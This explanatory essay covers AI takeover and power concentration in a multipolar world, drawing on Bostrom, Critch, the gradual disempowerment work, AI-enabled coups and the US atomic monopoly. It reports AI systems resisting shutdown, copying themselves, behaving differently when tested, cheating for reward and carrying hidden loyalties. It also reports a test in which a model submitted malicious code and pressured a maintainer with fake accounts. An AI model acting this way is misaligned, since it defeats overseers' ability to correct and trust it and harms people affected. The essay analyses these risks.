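Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how such pressure could build up quickly in a world with several AI powers. Once machines can do all human work, wages fall to what the machines cost to run, which may be less than a person needs to live on. The owners of capital become extremely rich. Digital workers can also copy themselves in moments, and if every copy is entitled to a share of common resources, their numbers grow until each has barely enough to keep running.

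This account assumes weak regulation and strong property rights, and governments could change both. They could tax the owners to support everybody else, or require anyone who makes a copy to provide for it. This becomes difficult if a rival without such rules grows faster.

### What it costs to keep one's values

Suppose two societies start equally rich. One grows at 6 percent a year, while the other grows at 5 percent because it keeps its holidays and lets people make the important decisions. After a century the second society is about 130 times as rich as it was, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 to 28 percent. If those choices slowed its growth only to 5.94 percent, its share would still be nearly 49 percent.

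Bostrom distinguishes between losing one's resources, as most hunter-gatherers did, and having a shrinking share of a growing total. The second could be quite comfortable, but he questions whether a society in that position could protect itself forever from rivals that cared only about expansion.

A strong advantage for defence would help a society avoid being displaced by its rivals. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. For thousands of years, farmers had no ships that could reach the islands, so they could not displace the islanders. A secure nuclear arsenal might protect a society in a similar way, at least against invasion.

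Competition also constrains countries less than these stories suggest. Many governments restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and the restrictions probably make their countries less competitive. Constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most efficient arrangements. Assadi accepts this but thinks it may be temporary. People today are far richer than survival requires, and technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out every inefficient custom. If growth stopped while populations kept rising, societies could keep fewer of those customs.

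*The Selfish Machine* offers another reply to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for survival and dominance. It argues that evolution becomes less like natural selection the more it is directed by intelligent agents, and that AI development resembles the domestication of animals. This is more reassuring about what one careful developer might produce than about rival powers, because each power can direct its own AI but not the competition between them. Chicken breeders also select deliberately, yet competition to produce cheap meat has led them to breed birds that grow too fast for their legs to support them.

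### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how an economy might slip away from the people who own it:

1. Companies buy software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it.
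3. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators and courts find little to object to.
4. By the time people see the danger, they depend on the companies and cannot shut them down.
5. The machines use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate to avoid being left behind, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who is in front. Making one company's AI safer might therefore change very little, and Critch also wants agreements that reduce the pressure to compete.

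In the version with the banks, countries compete with each other. Some governments relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter governments then have to do the same or lose influence. A country in this position can remain independent and still be unable to choose its own economic system.

Critch also describes a "flash war", in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and threaten massive retaliation. One system malfunctions, reports an attack and starts a war that kills everyone. Leaving the decision to a person does not help in his example, because that person sees the same false report and has orders to retaliate.

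A weak point of Critch's production web story is that much of the disaster comes from AI that doesn't do what its owners want, which could happen without any rivalry. The companies' real goals in the story are an opaque product of their training. If each company's AI served its owners faithfully, it would make sure they had water to drink.

Competition could still cause the owners to give up control. A board of directors that checks every decision may lose business to one that checks none, and then stop checking too, even though all the boards would prefer a rule that made everyone check. Human control may be much harder to preserve under competition than human comfort. Keeping people fed and comfortable might cost a rich, automated economy very little, but a company that waits a week for a person to approve what AI could decide in a second might lose its business, and an army that does so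 might lose the war.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to governments and culture as well as companies. It argues that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs secret police, who might refuse an order. If AI could do all these jobs, people would lose influence that they have always had and so have never had to defend.

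Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can often listen to them less. AI companies could have a similar effect on a larger scale by becoming a source of income for every government. Competition between states would speed up this loss of citizens' influence, since a country that relied on people for defence or economic planning might fall behind one that gave AI more authority.

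One institution might protect people from another. For example, if workers lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder form of disempowerment the researchers describe, people stay rich and may still vote, but have less and less effect on what happens. In the extreme form, people can't afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In either case, citizens could lose control over how they live even if their country avoided foreign domination.

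The oil comparison only partly supports this argument. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. People who have strong institutions when the money arrives may be able to keep control of it. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so it has not faced anything like full automation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, and notes that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stopped while important work still required people, institutions would continue to need them. Gradual change also gives voters time to react while they still have power. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would react well enough, because companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence politics and public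 opinion. They argue from incentives and historical comparisons, and don't estimate how strong the effect would be. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### How rivals might limit competition

Groups have sometimes controlled destructive competition without a ruler forcing them to. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into fishing spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Governments have also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

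An agreement to keep people in charge of armies and companies would be harder to police than a fishing agreement. A fisher can see a boat in the wrong place, but a foreign inspector may not be able to tell whether a general makes decisions or just approves an AI's. The reward for breaking the agreement might also be much larger.

Assadi sees only three ways to prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. He argues that anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of them will exist. He gives no numbers, but suppose there is a 50 percent chance of no world government, a 60 percent chance that coordination then fails, and a 70 percent chance that defence is not strong enough if both are missing. The chance that all three are missing would be 21 percent. A world government would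 end the balance between separate powers, so rivals that wanted to stay independent would have to rely on coordination or a defensive advantage.

### Would the balance last?

Some people expect any balance to be brief. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters believe that once AI automates its own research, even a small gap can only grow. Two powers could then stay level only if they started almost exactly equal. But even if the gap widened for a while, followers could catch up once progress slowed.

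Even if several powers have superintelligent AI, Bostrom suggests that a second technological transition might later give one of them a decisive advantage. If each major discovery had a 2 percent chance of doing this, the chance that at least one of 50 discoveries would do so is about 64 percent. The risk would be lower if major discoveries eventually ran out or if rivals shared them quickly. Small differences in wealth could also compound until one power outgrew the others.

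The danger might come from a group nobody was watching. Assadi asks readers to imagine someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever rule the whole Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Persian and Byzantine empires, which had been rivals for centuries. Within a few decades, armies inspired by a new religion, Islam, had destroyed the Persian empire and taken much of the Byzantine empire's territory.

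Alliances can preserve a balance of power or end it. If three powers have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the world's strength, the two weaker ones can join together to hold back the strongest. But the two strongest could divide up the weakest, and then face each other with no third power to restrain them. A permanent alliance might also become a single state.

Rivals might also merge by choice. Bostrom discusses a treaty that would unite the powers after the transition to superintelligence, to avoid wars and arms races and share the resources of space. His essay *What is a Singleton?* adds that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies and regional diversity. It warns of the harm and risks of creating one by force while opponents still have significant power. A voluntary union would avoid such a war, but its members would face the same problem of trust as A and B, because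 a country that had given up its weapons could no longer enforce the terms on which it joined.

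## Who would control the advantage and whose vision would prevail

A group with a decisive advantage would still have to use it to create the society it wanted. The United States was in something like this position after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs. Its monopoly lasted from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In those four years the United States did not conquer the Soviet Union, force it to disarm, or stop its scientists from building a bomb.

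### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States had few atomic bombs at first. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the Berlin crisis of 1948, lists two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and those needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. Assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, so preparing all 50 of the 1948 bombs would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late in 1948 and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit its target. About half the simulated bombs missed by more than 10,000 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

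Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Even a large attack might not have been enough. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1949 study which concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and the Western powers could muster only about ten to defend Western Europe. American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could overrun the whole continent in about six months.

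Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to attack anyway, before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times agreed. In 1947, a panel that had studied atomic tests at Bikini Atoll proposed redefining aggression so that the United States could strike an enemy that was preparing to attack. The heads of the armed forces sent the report to President Harry Truman and marked the passages on striking first. Preventive war never became official policy, and Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile attributes this restraint partly to the American ideal of not striking first.

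Truman had his own reasons for holding back. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, the defence secretary asked him to transfer custody of the bombs from a civilian agency to the armed forces. Truman refused, saying that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people, according to Wellerstein (2025), a historian of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein argues that this aversion began in August 1945 (interview by Thomas, 2026, in *Q&A*). On this account, Truman learned only after the attack that Hiroshima was a city, and nobody had warned him that a second bomb would follow. Even so, in September 1948 he told military leaders that he would order the use of atomic bombs if it became necessary.

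The US nuclear monopoly probably made Soviet leaders more cautious. Stalin cut off West Berlin's road, rail and river links to the West in June 1948, but he let Western aircraft fly in supplies, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air routes. He ended the blockade the next year without getting what he wanted. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of the bomb, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought about it during the crisis. The same fear made them hurry to build their own bomb, which Stalin told his scientists would "remove the great danger from us".

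### How far the comparison with AI goes

Participants in an online discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* disagree about whether the United States held back during its nuclear monopoly because it could not have won or because it chose not to try. One thinks the United States probably had a decisive advantage and did not press it. Others reply that Soviet fighters could have shot down the slow American bombers, and that much of the Soviet nuclear programme was in secret locations. One of them thinks a ten-year monopoly would have been decisive but four years were too short. The stockpile figures support this view. When the monopoly ended, the United States had fewer than half of the 400 bombs its planners wanted, but it had more than tripled its stockpile in the final year, so a somewhat longer monopoly might have ended differently.

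A leader in AI might need less time than the United States did with its bombs, which took years to produce in quantity. Anyone with enough chips can copy a finished AI model almost at once. But if the leader also needed drones or missile interceptors, it would have to build them first.

A leader in AI might also find it harder to know how far ahead it was. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior officials did not believe the Soviets had a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that superintelligence would leave no such trace. A government might therefore have a decisive advantage without realizing it, or think it had one when its rival was just as far along. Some American planners in the 1940s expected the Soviet Union to need 10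 to 20 years to build a bomb. A government that similarly overestimates how long a rival will take to catch up in AI may wait too long to use its advantage.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's argument, gives his three reasons why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to rule the world. Governments dislike risking everything they have for the chance of more, members of a conquering coalition may turn on each other, and the human cost of bombing Soviet cities would have been immense. The last reason would be much weaker for a country whose AI could disarm every rival without killing anyone, so Truman's restraint is poor evidence of what a president with that option would do. It is also mostly evidence about Truman himself, since his military chiefs were open to striking first.

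Holding back was also dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes that the bomb gave the United States great influence, but that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had been before. Von Neumann wanted to attack early to avoid this danger, but his plan would have killed huge numbers of people to prevent a war that did not happen.

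### A country, a company or a few insiders

The American government owned all the atomic bombs, yet its officials fought over who should hold them. Private companies, by contrast, own the leading AI models. If one of them built AI that could dominate the world, its executives might want to get rich or to bring about their own idea of a good future. The president might want to defeat China, or political opponents at home. Voters might want something else, but they would have little say if the AI were built and used between elections.

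The government could take over the company or order it to cooperate. But in a fast takeoff, the people running the project might for a while be the only ones who knew what the AI could do, as Anthropic's staff were with Claude Mythos Preview. Even a few weeks could matter a great deal if AI were making years' worth of progress every month.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would let a very small group of such insiders, or even one person, take power in an established democracy, because they would no longer need human helpers. A general planning a coup today needs officers to pass on orders and soldiers to follow them. If the plot needs 50 officers, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is about 8 percent. AI that did these jobs and obeyed the general would remove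 that problem.

The paper describes three ways this could happen and proposes safeguards against each:

| Route to a coup | What normally prevents it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces staff with AI loyal only to that leader | Officials and soldiers can refuse illegal orders | AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with coups; no single person in command of all military AI |
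| Developers build hidden loyalties into AI that others use | Inspectors and users notice whom the AI serves | Independent audits, protection against tampering, and several suppliers for critical systems |
| A few people get exclusive access to the strongest AI | Opponents have tools that are about as good | Access for several institutions, and oversight of how insiders use the AI |

Hidden loyalties may be the hardest of these to detect. A company head could have military robots trained to pass every test and behave normally for years, then follow that person's orders on a particular day. Once AI does most of the work of building AI, a model with such a loyalty could pass it on to its successors. Auditors would have to find something that the model, and perhaps the company's owners, were concealing.

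Copies of the same model also tend to make the same decision. In a human army, some soldiers may obey an illegal order while others refuse, but a million copies of one AI might all obey. But if their makers had reliably trained them to refuse, the country would be safer than it is with human soldiers. The outcome depends heavily on who decides how to train the AI and whether anyone else can check the training.

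Comparable AI offers some protection against a power grab. As long as several American companies have models of similar quality, a plotter at one of them cannot count on having better AI than everyone else in the country. A single national project might help the United States stay ahead of China, but it would remove this check and give a few people control over the only AI at that level. Sharing the strongest AI more widely reduces that danger but makes theft easier, which could shorten the country's lead.

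### Whether the winner would control its AI

All of this assumes that the AI does what somebody wants. Rendall and colleagues argue that if superintelligence escaped human control, it might dominate the world itself, and the country that built it would be no better off than its rivals. Even without hating people, the AI might use up resources they needed while pursuing some other goal, much as builders flood an anthill to make a reservoir.

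Developers reward an AI in training for what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. Testing may not reveal the difference, because the newest models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. More power and a better chance of survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might resist its owners' attempts to switch it off. It could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. It might even send its code to a hostile government and offer to help that government dominate the world, in which case the leader in AI could lose both its AI and its lead.

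Current AI already breaks rules to get results. In a July 2026 test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off some safeguards and said no harm resulted. This was far less serious than taking over a country, but the same kind of behaviour would be disastrous in an AI strong enough to win a war.

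In November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models more for high scores than for helping people, and that the models are learning to cheat. Axios reported the same month that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, so a company that hides its best AI to protect its lead still has to control it.

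Others expect researchers to solve the problem as AI improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe two reasons for this optimism. Stronger models give safety researchers more realistic systems to study, and the models can do some of the research themselves, as Claude agents have done at Anthropic. Fearon also doubts that anyone can say much about a superintelligence that, by definition, people cannot yet imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being unlikely.

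Nobody has shown that current methods will work on AI much smarter than its makers, and reports from inside the leading companies suggest that these methods are already becoming less reliable. But the reports are employees' accounts of models that outsiders cannot examine. They are good evidence that the people closest to the technology are worried, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a takeover.

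Racing to build superintelligence can make a country's vision less likely to prevail if hurrying raises the risk of losing control. Suppose a country that races has a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence first and a 50 percent chance of controlling it. Its vision then has at most a 30 percent chance of prevailing. If slowing down lowered its chance of coming first to 40 percent but raised its chance of control to 90 percent, the maximum would rise to 36 percent. A government that mainly feared a rival's victory might still race, since slowing down would also give the rival a better chance of winning.

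AI that obeys its owner more reliably is more useful to a dictator or a group planning a coup. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that learning AI is easy to control could therefore make deliberate misuse more likely. Misuse and loss of control can also occur together. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would make it easy for AI with its own goals to seize power, because they would have to trust it with the coup and could not easily use people to check on it.

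### How an advantage could become permanent

Past dictatorships all faced threats they could not fully remove, such as the dictator's death, successors who changed course, rebellious generals and foreign invasion. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could eliminate nearly all of these threats. Robot police would never refuse an order, and AI could watch every citizen and detect lies almost perfectly. A ruler could then lock in a political system, making it very hard for anyone ever to change.

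In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that such a system could be built to pursue the same values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, if nothing outside it was strong enough to stop it. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the founders' wishes differently. An AI that understood those wishes in detail could keep applying them to new situations long after the founders had died. Its owners could store copies in many places, compare them regularly and restore any damaged copy from the others. The AI could also check the systems that ran the government and replace any that had begun to pursue different goals.

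They consider such long periods possible because information can be copied and the copies checked for errors. If each of five copies independently has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between two checks, the chance that a majority do is about 1 in 100,000. More copies and more frequent checks would reduce it further. But this protects only against independent errors. A mistake in the original would be in every copy, and the system would preserve it along with everything else.

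Finnveden and his co-authors argue only that lock-in would be technically possible. It would require AI that its owners could control, which they may not have, and either a dominant institution or an agreement among the most powerful institutions to set one up. If several powers kept comparable AI without such an agreement, one of them might make its own system permanent at home, but it could not impose that system on the others, and a rival might still overthrow it.

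The winners might also choose not to make their values permanent. Aschenbrenner supports democracy partly because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes. A ruler certain of being right wouldn't hesitate for that reason. One participant in the discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* worries that AI could freeze people's mistaken moral views before they have time to correct them. Even a well-meaning winner could do this by accident. Yet some kinds of permanence might be welcome, such as a lasting ban on slavery or a guarantee that different societies could go their own way.

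### Proposals for using a lead

Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to get about two years ahead. It could then use part of that lead to make the AI safer, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Once it was clear that the alliance would win, it would offer China and other rivals a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, if they accepted limits on dangerous AI. He models this offer on the bargain over nuclear weapons, in which countries without them got help with peaceful nuclear technology.

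The plan needs a longer lead than anyone seems to have. With the best Chinese models only months behind, a six-month pause could use up the entire American lead. Aschenbrenner recognized that rivals might sabotage the project or attack while they still could, so the most dangerous period could come just before he wants to offer the deal.

The rivals would also have to trust the winner to keep its promise after they had lost the power to resist. The United States made a related offer in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic weapons under an international agency and prevented any great power from vetoing punishments for violations. Stalin rejected the plan because the United States and its allies could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union, as Dialogue Review recounts. China might object for the same reason to any AI agency in which American allies had a majority, but its choice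 would be harder than Stalin's if it had no chance of catching up.

Sharing the benefits could be cheap for the winner. If two economies started at 100 and the leader's grew to 1,000 while the other's stayed the same, giving away a tenth of the leader's output would double the other country's income. A country that expected this would have less reason to fear coming second. But the leader could stop paying at any time. An agreement made while each side still has something to bargain with would be easier to enforce, which is an argument against waiting until victory is certain.

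Using a lead to improve safety is also difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer stays safe only while its AI is no more capable than its safety methods can handle. When testing shows that the AI is about to pass that point, the developer has to stop. Testing is therefore of little use to a country that has decided to continue regardless of the results. Racing also leaves less time for research at each stage. If progress is twice as fast, a model that would have been the newest for six months is out of date after three.

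Some of the necessary work isn't technical. Legislatures need time to decide who may command AI soldiers, and governments need time to negotiate. Faster AI research may not speed up either very much. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to see what a project is doing or to object. A leader that wants to use its time well would therefore have to begin this work before it knew whether it would win.

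An alliance of democracies could restrain its own leading member as well as its enemies, because several governments would have to approve any attempt to impose a new order on the world. That works only if the other members could act if the leading member ignored them. If all the chips and models were in the United States, its allies could protest but would be relying on the same American promise as China.
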